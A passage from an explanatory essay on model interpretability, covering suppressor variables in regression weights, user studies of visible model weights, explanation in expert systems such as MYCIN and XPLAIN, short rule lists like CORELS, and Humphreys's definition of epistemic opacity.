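The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly with weights of 1 and −1, although x₂ contains none of the signal. In another example, the uninformative sensor gets twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign. The informative sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the task and the uninformative one 0.04, but combining the two raises the correlation to 0.92. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave the tissue that needed removing.

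The least-squares formula shows why the usual warning signs fail here. If s and d are independent and vary equally, the two sensors have a correlation of 0.71, and R is (0.71, 0). The formula then gives standardised weights of 1.41 and −1. The inflation factor is 2, far below the threshold of 10. Collecting more data would not change the weights, because they are the best ones for prediction.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated the best weights for a more general problem, in which a model sorts examples into two classes and the two inputs share only part of their noise. The suppressor's weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative input, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ and s₂ are the amounts of noise in the informative input and the suppressor.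 The suppressor's weight is therefore zero only if the noise is uncorrelated or the informative input has no noise.

Haufe and colleagues propose correcting the weights by multiplying them by the table of relationships among the inputs. For standardised data, this means calculating Cw. In the northern branch, last year's income gets 0.9 × 0.737 − 0.263 = 0.4, which is its correlation with repayment. The correction reverses the step in which least squares multiplied R by C⁻¹. For the two sensors, it correctly gives 0.71 and 0.

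Wilming and colleagues tested this correction and many explanation methods in a 2021 paper. They generated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. An image's class affected its two left corners, and a disturbance affected its two upper corners. The upper right corner was therefore unrelated to the class, but a model could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left. Logistic regressions classified the images almost perfectly when the signal was strong enough.

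The raw weights of these regressions highlighted the upper right corner, as did most of the explanation methods, including the local linear method by Ribeiro and colleagues. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of relevant from irrelevant pixels, that method levelled off at around 0.6. The corrected weights came close to 1. The conditions favoured both the correction, which is designed for such linear data, and the raw weights, since no model could have suited the data better than a linear one.

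Some researchers now apply the correction routinely. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, warns that its regression weights "cannot be directly interpreted" and reports the corrected values instead. With ordinary least squares, however, the corrected values are correlations that an analyst could have calculated from the data without training a model, so they describe the data correctly but no longer show what is particular to the model.

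### Knowing the function and knowing what its weights signify

Wilming and colleagues believe that such examples refute the widely accepted view that linear models are easy to interpret. A defender of linear regression can reply that the examples don't make the formula harder to read. The northern model multiplies two numbers by 0.737 and −0.263 and adds the results. If an applicant asks whether her higher income last year counted against her, the correct answer is yes, and she can work out by how much. The weight for being male in the disease model is just as accurate about that model, which subtracts 10 from every man's reading.

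The reply is correct, but it covers only one of the things that people want from a weight. A person who knows the northern model's two weights knows its function completely, in Räz's sense, because she can say how any change in the inputs would change the output. She doesn't know whether people with higher past incomes tend to repay more. To find out, she would need the correlations among the inputs, which are a fact about the borrowers and appear nowhere in the model. (Whether a rise in someone's income would cause her to repay more is a further question, which the correlations don't settle either.)

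Wilming and colleagues similarly distinguish inputs that influence a model's decisions from inputs that are statistically related to the target, and they argue that only the related ones should count as important. Whether that definition is right depends on what the person wants to find out. It suits a scientist who wants to know which brain regions are involved in a disease. It would not suit a hospital deciding which facts it must record for the model to work, since the disease model would make many more mistakes without the patient's sex. It also would not suit a regulator checking whether a lender's model uses sex at all.

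A weight can be less useful than it seems, even as knowledge of the function. It gives the effect of raising one input while the others stay fixed, but when inputs are correlated, they may hardly ever vary that way. For example, only a ten-thousandth of the variance in the weighted mean of atomic radius is independent of the other 80 inputs. To raise it by one standard deviation with the others fixed, a material would have to depart from the usual relationship between the inputs by about 100 times the typical amount. The formula still gives an exact prediction for this material, but nothing in the data supports that prediction.

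Weights also depend on who is in the data. Lin and colleagues point out that when the true relationship is curved, the best-fitting straight line can change with the range of inputs. If extra income helps borrowers a lot up to $60,000 and hardly at all after that, a lender with poor customers will find a large weight for income and a lender with rich customers will find a small one. Both lenders can read their own formulas, but neither weight describes the effect of income in general.

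The distinction affects the comparison with neural networks. The regression is clearly easier to understand as a function, because no single parameter of the loan network gives the effect of a late payment. But it has no such advantage for people who want to know how an input is related to the outcome, since they have to look at the data in either case. The distinction also weakens the case for calling the regression decomposable, which requires each parameter to have an intuitive meaning. Everyone understands what last year's income is, but a weight that changes sign when the analyst adds or drops another input has a meaning only in relation to the rest of the model.

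### What people do with weights they can see

The defender's reply assumes that people who can see the formula will understand what the model does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. In each group, half saw the weights and half saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models' rounded predictions were identical for typical apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

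In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

People who saw the two weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. In a small pilot study for a later experiment, people who saw this model made first estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. But people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing, worse than those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result. A sum of eight terms is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since a person with a pencil could do it in a minute or two. Most participants apparently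 didn't, and the extra numbers seem to have made guessing harder.

Multicollinearity also affected the eight-input model, which gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms because that number is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the negative weight confused people or looked like a mistake, and that it may have made them less willing to follow the model.

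Seeing a simple formula did not lead people to use the model better. On typical apartments, people who saw the two-input model with its weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate on average than they were. In the first experiment, those who saw the simple formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

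The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. Both had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms, and the models overpriced them because they added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

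A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to match typical American ones, gave the same results. In a third, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they learned that there was a model. Seeing the weights then neither helped nor hindered them in correcting the errors, and it didn't affect how far they moved from their first estimate towards the model's.

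The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-input model, and some saw a message in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no message, but the difference was no longer significant when there was one. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a red warning would probably help regardless of why people had overlooked the bathrooms. It is also a little surprising that just two weights could overwhelm people.

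These results come from laypeople, one kind of model and one task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do not conclude that designers should hide the weights. They suggest that people should make their own estimate before they see the model, and that designers could hide its details until someone asks for them. They found the trick apartments by looking at the regression. When they noticed how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price, they knew at once where the model would go wrong. They write that debugging the model and analysing it in detail would have been harder with a black box.

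## What the rules of a rule system reveal

A regression weight depends on which other inputs the model contains, whereas a rule seems more self-contained. A reader can understand "If there are four or more late payments, refuse" without looking at the lender's other rules. The "inherent interpretability" that *Bridging the Transparency Gap* attributes to expert systems seems to rest on this ability to understand each rule on its own. The people who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s had reason to find out how much a person can learn from a single rule, because doctors and students wanted the programs to justify their advice.

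### How MYCIN answered questions

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating certain infections, including meningitis. One of its simplest rules, Rule 009, helps identify an organism grown from a patient's sample. If the organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty of 0.8, where 1 means definite.

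MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It collects the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal and checks their conditions. If it lacks the information to check a condition, getting that information becomes a new goal, and the program either looks for rules that would provide it or asks the doctor.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program uses this chain of goals to answer questions. During a consultation, it keeps a "history tree" that records each goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and the condition that failed in each unsuccessful rule. When a doctor types WHY, the program goes one step up the tree and prints the rule that needs the information. When the doctor types HOW, it goes one step down and prints whatever established a fact. The program can put any rule into English because all the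 rules are built from a library of 60 parts, each with a sentence template.

In the sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor asks why. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It already has evidence that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 gives a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the doctor asks why again, the program gives its next goal, which is to identify the organism. When the doctor asks how it knows that the organism can grow with or without oxygen and that it is gram-negative, the program cites Rule 027 for the first fact and the doctor's own answer to question 11 for the second.

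The advantage of these answers over post hoc explanations is that they can't describe a different line of reasoning from the one the program followed, because they come from the rules that produced the advice and a record of their use. Scott and colleagues wrote that printing the rules is enough to explain an action, provided that the rules adequately show why the program took it.

### Reasons that the rules leave out

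Clancey, one of the paper's authors, found that MYCIN's rules often failed this condition. He was building GUIDON, a program that used the rules to teach medical students, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

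In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that in 1975, soon after he joined the project, he wrote an essay on why this rule was so difficult to understand. He knew what all the words meant, but not why the rule was correct.

A doctor needs the missing reason to know when to break the rule. If a child is likely to die of an infection that tetracycline would cure, saving the child matters more than preventing black teeth. Reasons also help with cases that no rule covers. Clancey mentions a San Francisco Bay Area outbreak of a form of meningitis that people normally caught only by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organisms to the Bay Area. To make sense of this, a doctor has to know how the disease spreads, not just a rule about travel.

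When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. Justifications also have no natural stopping point. Justifying the tetracycline rule, for example, could lead from teeth to bones to the chemistry of how the drug binds. Clancey concludes that the right amount of detail depends on what the recipient already knows and how deeply they need to understand the rule.

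Adding detail does not always help, either. Another rule is a table of more than a dozen numbers, which divides protein levels in a patient's spinal fluid into five ranges and gives each range several certainties for and against different types of meningitis. An expert summed it up for Clancey: a level below 40 makes him think of a virus, and a level above 100 makes him think of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. This summary is less precise than the rule but much easier to understand, and a student who memorised the whole table might never work it out.

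A defender of rule systems can answer much of this as a defender of linear regression would. The tetracycline rule is clear as an instruction. Clancey knew which patients it applied to and what it forbade, but he lacked knowledge of medicine. On this view, the rule is transparent and only the world it deals with is opaque. The reply works for the tetracycline rule, but Clancey also found that the rules hid something about the program itself.

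### Strategy in the order of the conditions

One of MYCIN's rules for meningitis has five conditions, in this order:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. There is only circumstantial evidence about its cause.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence that the cause is one of two bacteria, *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

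The order of the conditions determines how the consultation proceeds, because MYCIN checks them from top to bottom and each check can set off a new search or a new question to the doctor. The order makes no logical difference, since the conclusion follows only if all the conditions are true. The first and third conditions make the program establish that there is meningitis before it asks whether bacteria are the cause, and establish both before it considers particular bacteria. The fourth keeps the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. Only the fifth condition contains the medical evidence that the rule is about.

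The rule does not distinguish these jobs. Clancey worked out the overall plan by diagramming how the goals in the whole rule set depend on each other. He found that the program narrows down the diagnosis from general to specific, as a doctor might, although no rule describes this plan or even states that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The order of the rules is also misleading. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, and a rule's number reflects only when someone entered it. MYCIN considers alcoholism before steroid treatment because the alcoholism rule is number 535 and the steroid rule is 543. A student watching a consultation might look for a medical reason, find none, and then assume that the order of conditions within a rule is arbitrary too, although whoever wrote the rule chose that order deliberately.

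The defender's reply doesn't cover this case, because someone who can't tell why the program asks its questions in a certain order has failed to understand the program rather than the disease. Nothing is hidden, since Clancey recovered the plan from the rules and knowledge of how MYCIN applies them, but he had to study the rule set as a whole.

The certainties are also less clear than they look. According to Clancey, the numbers in such rules reflect both the strength of the evidence for a diagnosis and how important it is to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment, so a dangerous infection can get a higher number than the evidence alone would justify. A reader would probably take 0.3 to measure only how strongly alcoholism points to *Diplococcus*.

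### Two attempts to supply the reasons

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge in a new system, NEOMYCIN. This took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote the original rules, because only they could explain what some of the conditions were for. *NEOMYCIN*, by Clancey and Letsinger, describes how the system separates what the old rules had mixed together. One part classifies diseases from general to specific. Another holds everyday facts, such as the link between age and alcoholism. The plan for reaching a diagnosis has its own rules, called meta-rules, which mention no particular disease. Under one meta-rule, if two diseases under consideration differ in how they develop, the program should ask a question that tells them apart.

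MYCIN had 40 pairs of rules about circumstantial evidence. One rule in each pair was for cases with laboratory results, and the other, which gave the circumstantial evidence more weight, was for cases without. No rule contained the principle behind them. NEOMYCIN avoids this repetition by having separate rules for weighing evidence. Its questions are also easier to follow. To find out whether a patient has leukaemia, it first asks whether anything has weakened the patient's defences against infection, as an experienced doctor would.

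NEOMYCIN did not make everything explicit. Clancey admits that the order of its meta-rules also embodies a strategy, since the program considers alternatives to a disease before that disease's subtypes. Someone could write further rules to explain this order, but those rules would also need an order. He later added that if a program is told exactly when to apply a strategy, it needs more information and may fail to apply the strategy where it would have helped. For example, doctors can follow the advice "ask general questions first" in many situations, but a program might follow it only under stated conditions, such as when the doctor is in a hurry.

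Swartout (1981) met the same problem in a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* reports informal trials from 1979 in which medical students and junior doctors ran the program and asked questions aloud. They asked how it had calculated something, why its advice was reasonable, and what its terms meant. One user wanted to know why the dose should go down temporarily. The answer was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. Another didn't know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal. Swartout did not formally analyse the recordings of the trials, so they show what kinds of questions came up but not how often.

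The program could answer only the first kind of question adequately. Like MYCIN, it produced explanations by translating its own instructions into English. For patients with too much calcium in their blood, its explanation was that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons. The second step is bookkeeping that a doctor would do without thinking, and Swartout found that mentioning it was more likely to confuse than to help. The explanation also left out the medical reason for the first step. Swartout compares the program to a cook, who can follow a recipe successfully without knowing why it includes baking powder. A program can likewise work without containing the knowledge that its programmer used to write it.

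His solution, XPLAIN, was to have a computer write the program and keep a record of how it did so. The computer starts with two kinds of knowledge:

- a model of causes and effects, in which too much calcium, too little potassium and too much digitalis can all lead to a dangerous heart rhythm;
- general principles, one of which is to give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that causes the same danger as the drug.

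The computer searches the model for conditions that fit the principle, finds calcium and potassium, and writes an instruction for each. When a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, the program can trace the instruction back to the principle and the causes behind it. It explains that low potassium and digitalis both make the dangerous rhythm more likely, so it will reduce the dose if potassium is low. Bookkeeping steps are labeled so that the program can leave them out of the explanation.

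In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) reports that the method reproduced major portions of the digitalis program and gave better explanations. That the explanations were better is his own judgement, but a reader who compares the two kinds of answer can see what he means. XPLAIN did not address questions about what terms mean, and it couldn't explain its most basic operations.

The improvement came from adding a record of how the program was designed, not from simplifying the instructions. A person could have read every instruction in the old program without finding the reason for the lower dose. If-then rules therefore make transparent what a system does, but not why its designers made it that way.

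Looking back in 1993, Clancey went further and wrote that being a "glass box" is a relation between a system's design and the practices of a community, rather than an inherent property of the system. His claim is close to Facchini and Termine's position, but it has better support than their examples of the neuroscientist and the biologist provide, because the physicians and the students were dealing with the same rules. The support is strongest for questions about a rule's purpose. It is weaker for questions about what a rule does, since a physician and a student who both read the tetracycline rule would agree about which children it applies to.

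### What happens as the rules multiply

MYCIN had several hundred rules, and R1, later called XCON, had thousands. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used R1 to check orders for its VAX-11 computers. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that it worked out what was missing from a customer's order or needed replacing, and drew diagrams of how the computer's 90 or so components fitted together. DEC's factories used it regularly from January 1980.

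By most accounts XCON was a success. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university lecture note, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was right in 95 to 98 percent of cases, and was thought to save DEC $25 million a year. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 per working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, to rewrite it in.

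XCON was hard to maintain even though its maintainers could read every one of its rules. Part of the difficulty was probably that the rules interacted through a shared working memory. XCON assembled its answer there step by step, and each rule could apply whenever the memory's contents matched its conditions. Anyone who changes a rule in such a system has to consider every other rule that the result might trigger. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* examined several programs that learn their own rules, including one with 113,938, and found that the more rules these programs had, the more of them a single change to the working memory affected.

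Large rule systems are not always so hard to maintain. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) examined several years of records from a company that sells Ripple-Down Rules, a method that lets experts add rules while a system is in use. The experts kept adding rules throughout that period, so good organisation can evidently keep a growing system usable. This doesn't show that any of them understood the whole system, because a person can add a correction for one kind of case without knowing what the other rules do.

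### Rules that depend on other rules

In an ordered list, even a single rule can be impossible to interpret without the others. The lender's list from the first section has three rules for refusing applicants and then ends with "Otherwise, lend". Suppose the lender wants to reward good customers and adds the rule "If the applicant has fully repaid an earlier loan, lend." If the lender puts this rule just before the last line, it changes nothing, because everyone who gets that far receives a loan anyway. Putting it at the top exempts good customers from all three refusals. The rule against debts above 40 percent of income then applies only to people who have never fully repaid a loan, even though its wording is the same.

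The problem grows with the length of the list. Suppose rule 12 of a longer list is "If income is above $80,000, lend." An applicant who earns $90,000 can't conclude that she will get the loan, because rule 12 applies only to people whom rules 1 to 11 don't cover. If each of those rules has two conditions, she has 22 conditions to check before she reaches rule 12. She also can't easily picture whom rule 12 applies to. A person gets past a two-condition rule by failing either condition, so there can be 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to get past all eleven rules by failing just one condition of each.

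MYCIN contained rules of this kind too. Rule 086 draws a conclusion about whether an organism needs oxygen, but only if its need for oxygen "is not known". MYCIN tries this rule after all the ordinary rules on the subject, so the condition means that none of them reached a conclusion. As Clancey points out, this saved the author from writing a long condition that excluded every case the other rules covered. The reader has to work out those exclusions to understand the rule.

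A forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, raises a similar difficulty, though its trees have no order. A lender's forest might have three trees with one question each and decide by majority vote. The first tree votes to lend if the applicant has made at most one late payment, the second if she earns at least $60,000, and the third if her debts take no more than 20 percent of her income. A second late payment then changes the decision only if the other two trees disagree with each other. Nobody could learn this from the first tree alone, because it doesn't mention income or debts.

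With three trees, a reader can still work out the overall rule, which is to lend to anyone who meets at least two of the three standards, but with 101 trees she can't. She can still follow one applicant through the forest. With three questions per tree, that takes 303 answers, or about 50 minutes at ten seconds each. She then knows the decision but not what would change it, because one tree's vote matters only when the other hundred are split evenly. If each tree has eight leaves, there are 8¹⁰¹ combinations of leaves, a number with 92 digits. Many are impossible because the trees test the same few inputs, but there can still be far too many left for anyone to survey.

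According to Räz, understanding a tree requires a short series of questions that describes each group of applicants. The groups in a forest are the overlaps between the groups of all its trees, and usually no short series of questions describes them. Every part of the forest is still readable, and the reader understands exactly how the parts combine.

### Short rule lists and the question of accuracy

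None of these problems need affect a list of three rules. Rudin accepts that logical models can be needlessly large, and blames the usual training methods, which add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 where five would be as accurate. CORELS avoids this by searching for the best possible list under a penalty for each rule, like the one suggested for the lender's list in the first section. The search is hard, because the number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts allow CORELS to find the best list for a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

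1. He is a man aged 18 to 20.
2. The person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. The person has more than three prior offences.

If none of the three rules applies, the list predicts no arrest. The rules all make the same prediction, so their order doesn't matter and a reader can read each one on its own. This makes the list easier to understand than its length alone would suggest.

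Rudin reports that the list matches COMPAS in overall accuracy on the Florida data, and roughly matches its rates of each kind of error. The list also has practical advantages. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms, which have 130 entries, will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries. A judge who sees the list also knows at once that it ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise it.

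But the comparison with COMPAS doesn't show that a simple model can match a complex one. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner disclosed it. Her better evidence is from other studies, where standard machine learning and interpretable models predicted new arrests about equally well for many types of crime and many definitions of reoffending. She also reports that when she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. She argues that interpretability makes a model more accurate in such cases.

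Her claim is limited to data with meaningful inputs, and even there it rests partly on her experience. She has worked on many high-stakes problems in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, and writes that she has not yet met one that needs a black box. This is a good reason to try a simple model first, but another analyst might still meet such a problem. She also admits that simple models can take more computing and more expert time to build, though she considers a bad decision about someone's freedom or health worse than this extra effort.

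Rudin makes a similar case for scoring systems, which are linear models with a few whole-number weights. A person adds up the points and reads off the risk. Criminologists have used them since at least 1928, when the Burgess model gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" to predict whether they would violate parole. Anyone can follow this system and see what is wrong with it. Modern versions use machine learning to choose the points. One that predicts new arrests has five terms, each weighted 1 or −1.

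These results answer the practical objection that simple models lose too much accuracy, but they don't explain what makes the models transparent. The CORELS list, for example, predicts no arrest for a woman with three prior offences at 20, arrest from 21 to 23, and no arrest again at 24. A reader can notice this oddity in a minute, which would be very hard with a secret formula or a large network, but the list contains no reason for it. MYCIN's rules at least had authors whom Clancey could question, whereas no one decided that 21 was the right age for this rule. The algorithm produced that cutoff because the resulting list had the lowest total of errors and penalties on the Florida records.

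Rudin would not consider this a failure of transparency, because she uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works. She also holds that no single definition of interpretability fits every field. In some fields, a short list of rules may matter less than a guarantee that a predicted risk never falls as a certain input rises.

Rudin proposes a possible law that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Courts can measure whether two models are equally accurate, but they would have more difficulty deciding whether a list of 50 rules or a forest of five trees still counts as interpretable. Rudin wants experts in each field to settle what interpretability means there, so the same list could be legal in a hospital and illegal in a bank.

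## Epistemic opacity: what a person does not know about a process

A list of simple models would not settle the borderline cases under Rudin's proposed law. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity without such a list. He was writing about computer simulations of systems such as the climate, but researchers now also apply his definition to AI.

In 2004 Humphreys called the relationship between the initial and final states of many simulations "epistemically opaque" ("epistemic" means concerned with knowledge). His reason, which Beisbart (2021) quotes in *Opacity thought through*, was that "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". He published a general definition in 2009. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, describes it as the earliest and most frequently cited definition in the literature on AI. It has two parts:

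- A process is epistemically opaque to X at time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

### The definition clause by clause

Humphreys defines opacity for a process rather than a system, so the process of making a prediction can be transparent to someone who knows nothing about how the system was trained.

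X is whoever is trying to know the process. Humphreys meant to include non-human knowers, so a calculation could be opaque to people and transparent to a machine. The time t matters because people learn. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) sets a stricter time limit, under which the test is whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in time to make it.

Because of the word "all", a process is opaque even to a person who knows every element but one. The word also rules out degrees of opacity, whereas *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro, 2020) argues that opacity comes in degrees.

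"Know" can mean several things. Beisbart asks whether X must know that an element exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, use justification instead of knowledge. They call an algorithm opaque to a person who lacks justification for its input, procedure or output. In one of their examples, a program classifies a photo of a cat as a dog, the user doesn't believe it, and the program therefore counts as opaque to her. But people sometimes reject an output because they understand the procedure. The loan regression gives one rich borrower a 125 percent chance of repaying, and anyone who can read the formula knows that this is wrong and how it came about.

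The "nature" of X covers lasting limits, such as how much information a human being can take in. Greif warns against reading "essentially" too strongly. A process is essentially opaque to X if X has no realistic way around these limits, but it could still be transparent to a different kind of mind.

That leaves the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys added only that what counts as relevant depends on the type of process.

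### Three calculations

Suppose a clerk calculates one applicant's score by hand with the regression that has 50,000 inputs, which takes almost six days. On the third day the calculation is opaque to her, because she has not reached the remaining steps. When she finishes, she has checked every step but can't remember most of them, so whether she knows them all depends on whether her notebook counts as part of her knowledge. The calculation is opaque to a manager who reads only the total, but not essentially opaque, because he could spend a week checking the notebook.

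Beisbart's main example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office. A run that covers 400 years in half-hour steps has about seven million steps. Spending one second on each step, without looking at the many calculations inside it, would take a person 81 days. Nobody could check all those calculations in a lifetime, so the run is essentially opaque to human beings.

*Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* (Boge and Grünke, 2019) discusses a neural network that sorts records of particle collisions. The paper is also a chapter of Grünke's thesis, *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (2022). The network has five hidden layers of 300 units each, and so 360,000 weights between those layers. At ten seconds per multiplication, a very patient person could work through that part of a single prediction in about six weeks without breaks. Training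 takes far more calculation, because the network learned from 2.6 million simulated collisions and training can require tens of thousands of passes through the data. The prediction is therefore opaque to nearly everyone, but only the training is clearly essentially opaque.

None of these judgments depends on a comparison with a simpler model. They also contradict the usual ranking, which treats regression as more transparent than neural networks. The loan network becomes transparent after a few minutes of study, but the large regression takes at least a week.

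### Which elements are relevant?

The verdicts depended on what counted as a step. The particle network has 360,000 weights between its hidden layers, but a signal can travel through those layers along 300⁵ (about 2.4 trillion) paths. At one per second, a person would need 100 hours to read all the weights and 77,000 years to trace all the paths. Whether the network is essentially opaque to her may depend on whether she has to know the weights or the paths.

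If a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know every element of it, almost every process is opaque. A simulation program with tens of thousands of lines can become several million lines when a computer translates it into instructions for its hardware, and the chips carry out those instructions through electrical processes. A loan officer who runs the three-input regression on her laptop doesn't know the instructions or electrical processes involved. By that standard, both the regression and a pocket calculator are opaque to her.

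If only some elements of a process count, someone has to specify which ones. Beisbart presents this as a dilemma for simulations. If we divide the climate run into large units, such as the state of the climate at each reported date, the units are clearly relevant, but scientists know them because they are in the output. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Humphreys himself accepted that leaving out details can improve understanding, and compared simulations to scientific instruments, which people use without knowing much about how they work.

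X's own interests also can't be the standard for what is relevant. If they were, a lender who didn't care how his model worked would have no relevant elements left to learn, and the model would be transparent to him. Greif notes that in many cases there is no universal standard, and that several authors, including Zednik, tie opacity to particular stakeholders with their own knowledge and intentions.

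Durán and Formanek proposed a solution in 2018. They treat a simulation as a long argument from starting conditions and assumptions to a result, and call it opaque to a person who can't access and survey all the steps of that argument. They took the idea from a debate about the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, too many for a person to check by hand. Beisbart agrees that the proposal avoids the dilemma, since a person can't check the whole climate run no matter how it is divided. But he objects that it only renames a familiar problem. Simulation scientists have long known that they can't check programs by hand, so they test them on problems with known solutions instead.

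According to Boge and Grünke, information about a process is relevant to a person interested in its output only if it helps to justify accepting the output for its intended purpose, or gives insight into how the process leads from input to output. Many lines of code are irrelevant by this definition.

Boge and Grünke apply their definition to the simulations behind ATLAS, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN. The code runs to about a million lines, written by many programmers, and no one could review it all. But physicists understand the models before anyone writes the code that implements them. They also test each new piece of code on its own and together with the rest, so they know where to look when something goes wrong. Boge and Grünke conclude that some individuals achieve a fair degree of transparency. Part of their evidence is thin, since they rely on conversations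 with physicists and a blog post by one of them, who wrote that "few people" really understand the simulation, which they take to mean that some do. Their definition also leaves some of the difficulty unresolved in the word "insight", because a programmer hunting for a bug needs a different kind of insight from a physicist reading a graph.

### Three depths of opacity

Boge and Grünke also extend Humphreys's two definitions to three:

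| Depth | Who lacks a relevant element? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | X, at time t | The large regression, to a manager who reads only the total |
| Essentially opaque | X, at every time | The particle network's training, to any human being |
| Fundamentally opaque | Everyone, at every time | Possibly a particle's exact velocity in one version of quantum theory |

The last row describes a version of quantum theory that goes back to the physicist David Bohm. In this version, the particle has an exact velocity, but no conceivable experiment could reveal it.

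The second row differs slightly from Humphreys's wording. Humphreys required that X be unable to know all the elements, whereas Boge and Grünke require only that X never does. They make the change to avoid assumptions about what is possible. Oddly, though, if the manager intends to check the clerk's notebook but dies first, their definition makes the calculation essentially opaque to him, even though nothing in his nature prevented him from knowing all its elements.

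Laplace's demon can help separate essential from fundamental opacity. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future. A more modest demon, which only calculates far faster than any human, could follow every step of a climate simulation. It could also follow a network's training if it knew the data and the initial weights, so neither process is fundamentally opaque.

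Boge and Grünke attribute the opacity of simulations to complexity. In machine learning, they also attribute it to the method, because the training procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly without a researcher directing each change. The physicists who wrote the ATLAS code could draw on their understanding of the physics, whereas nobody chose the weights of the particle network.

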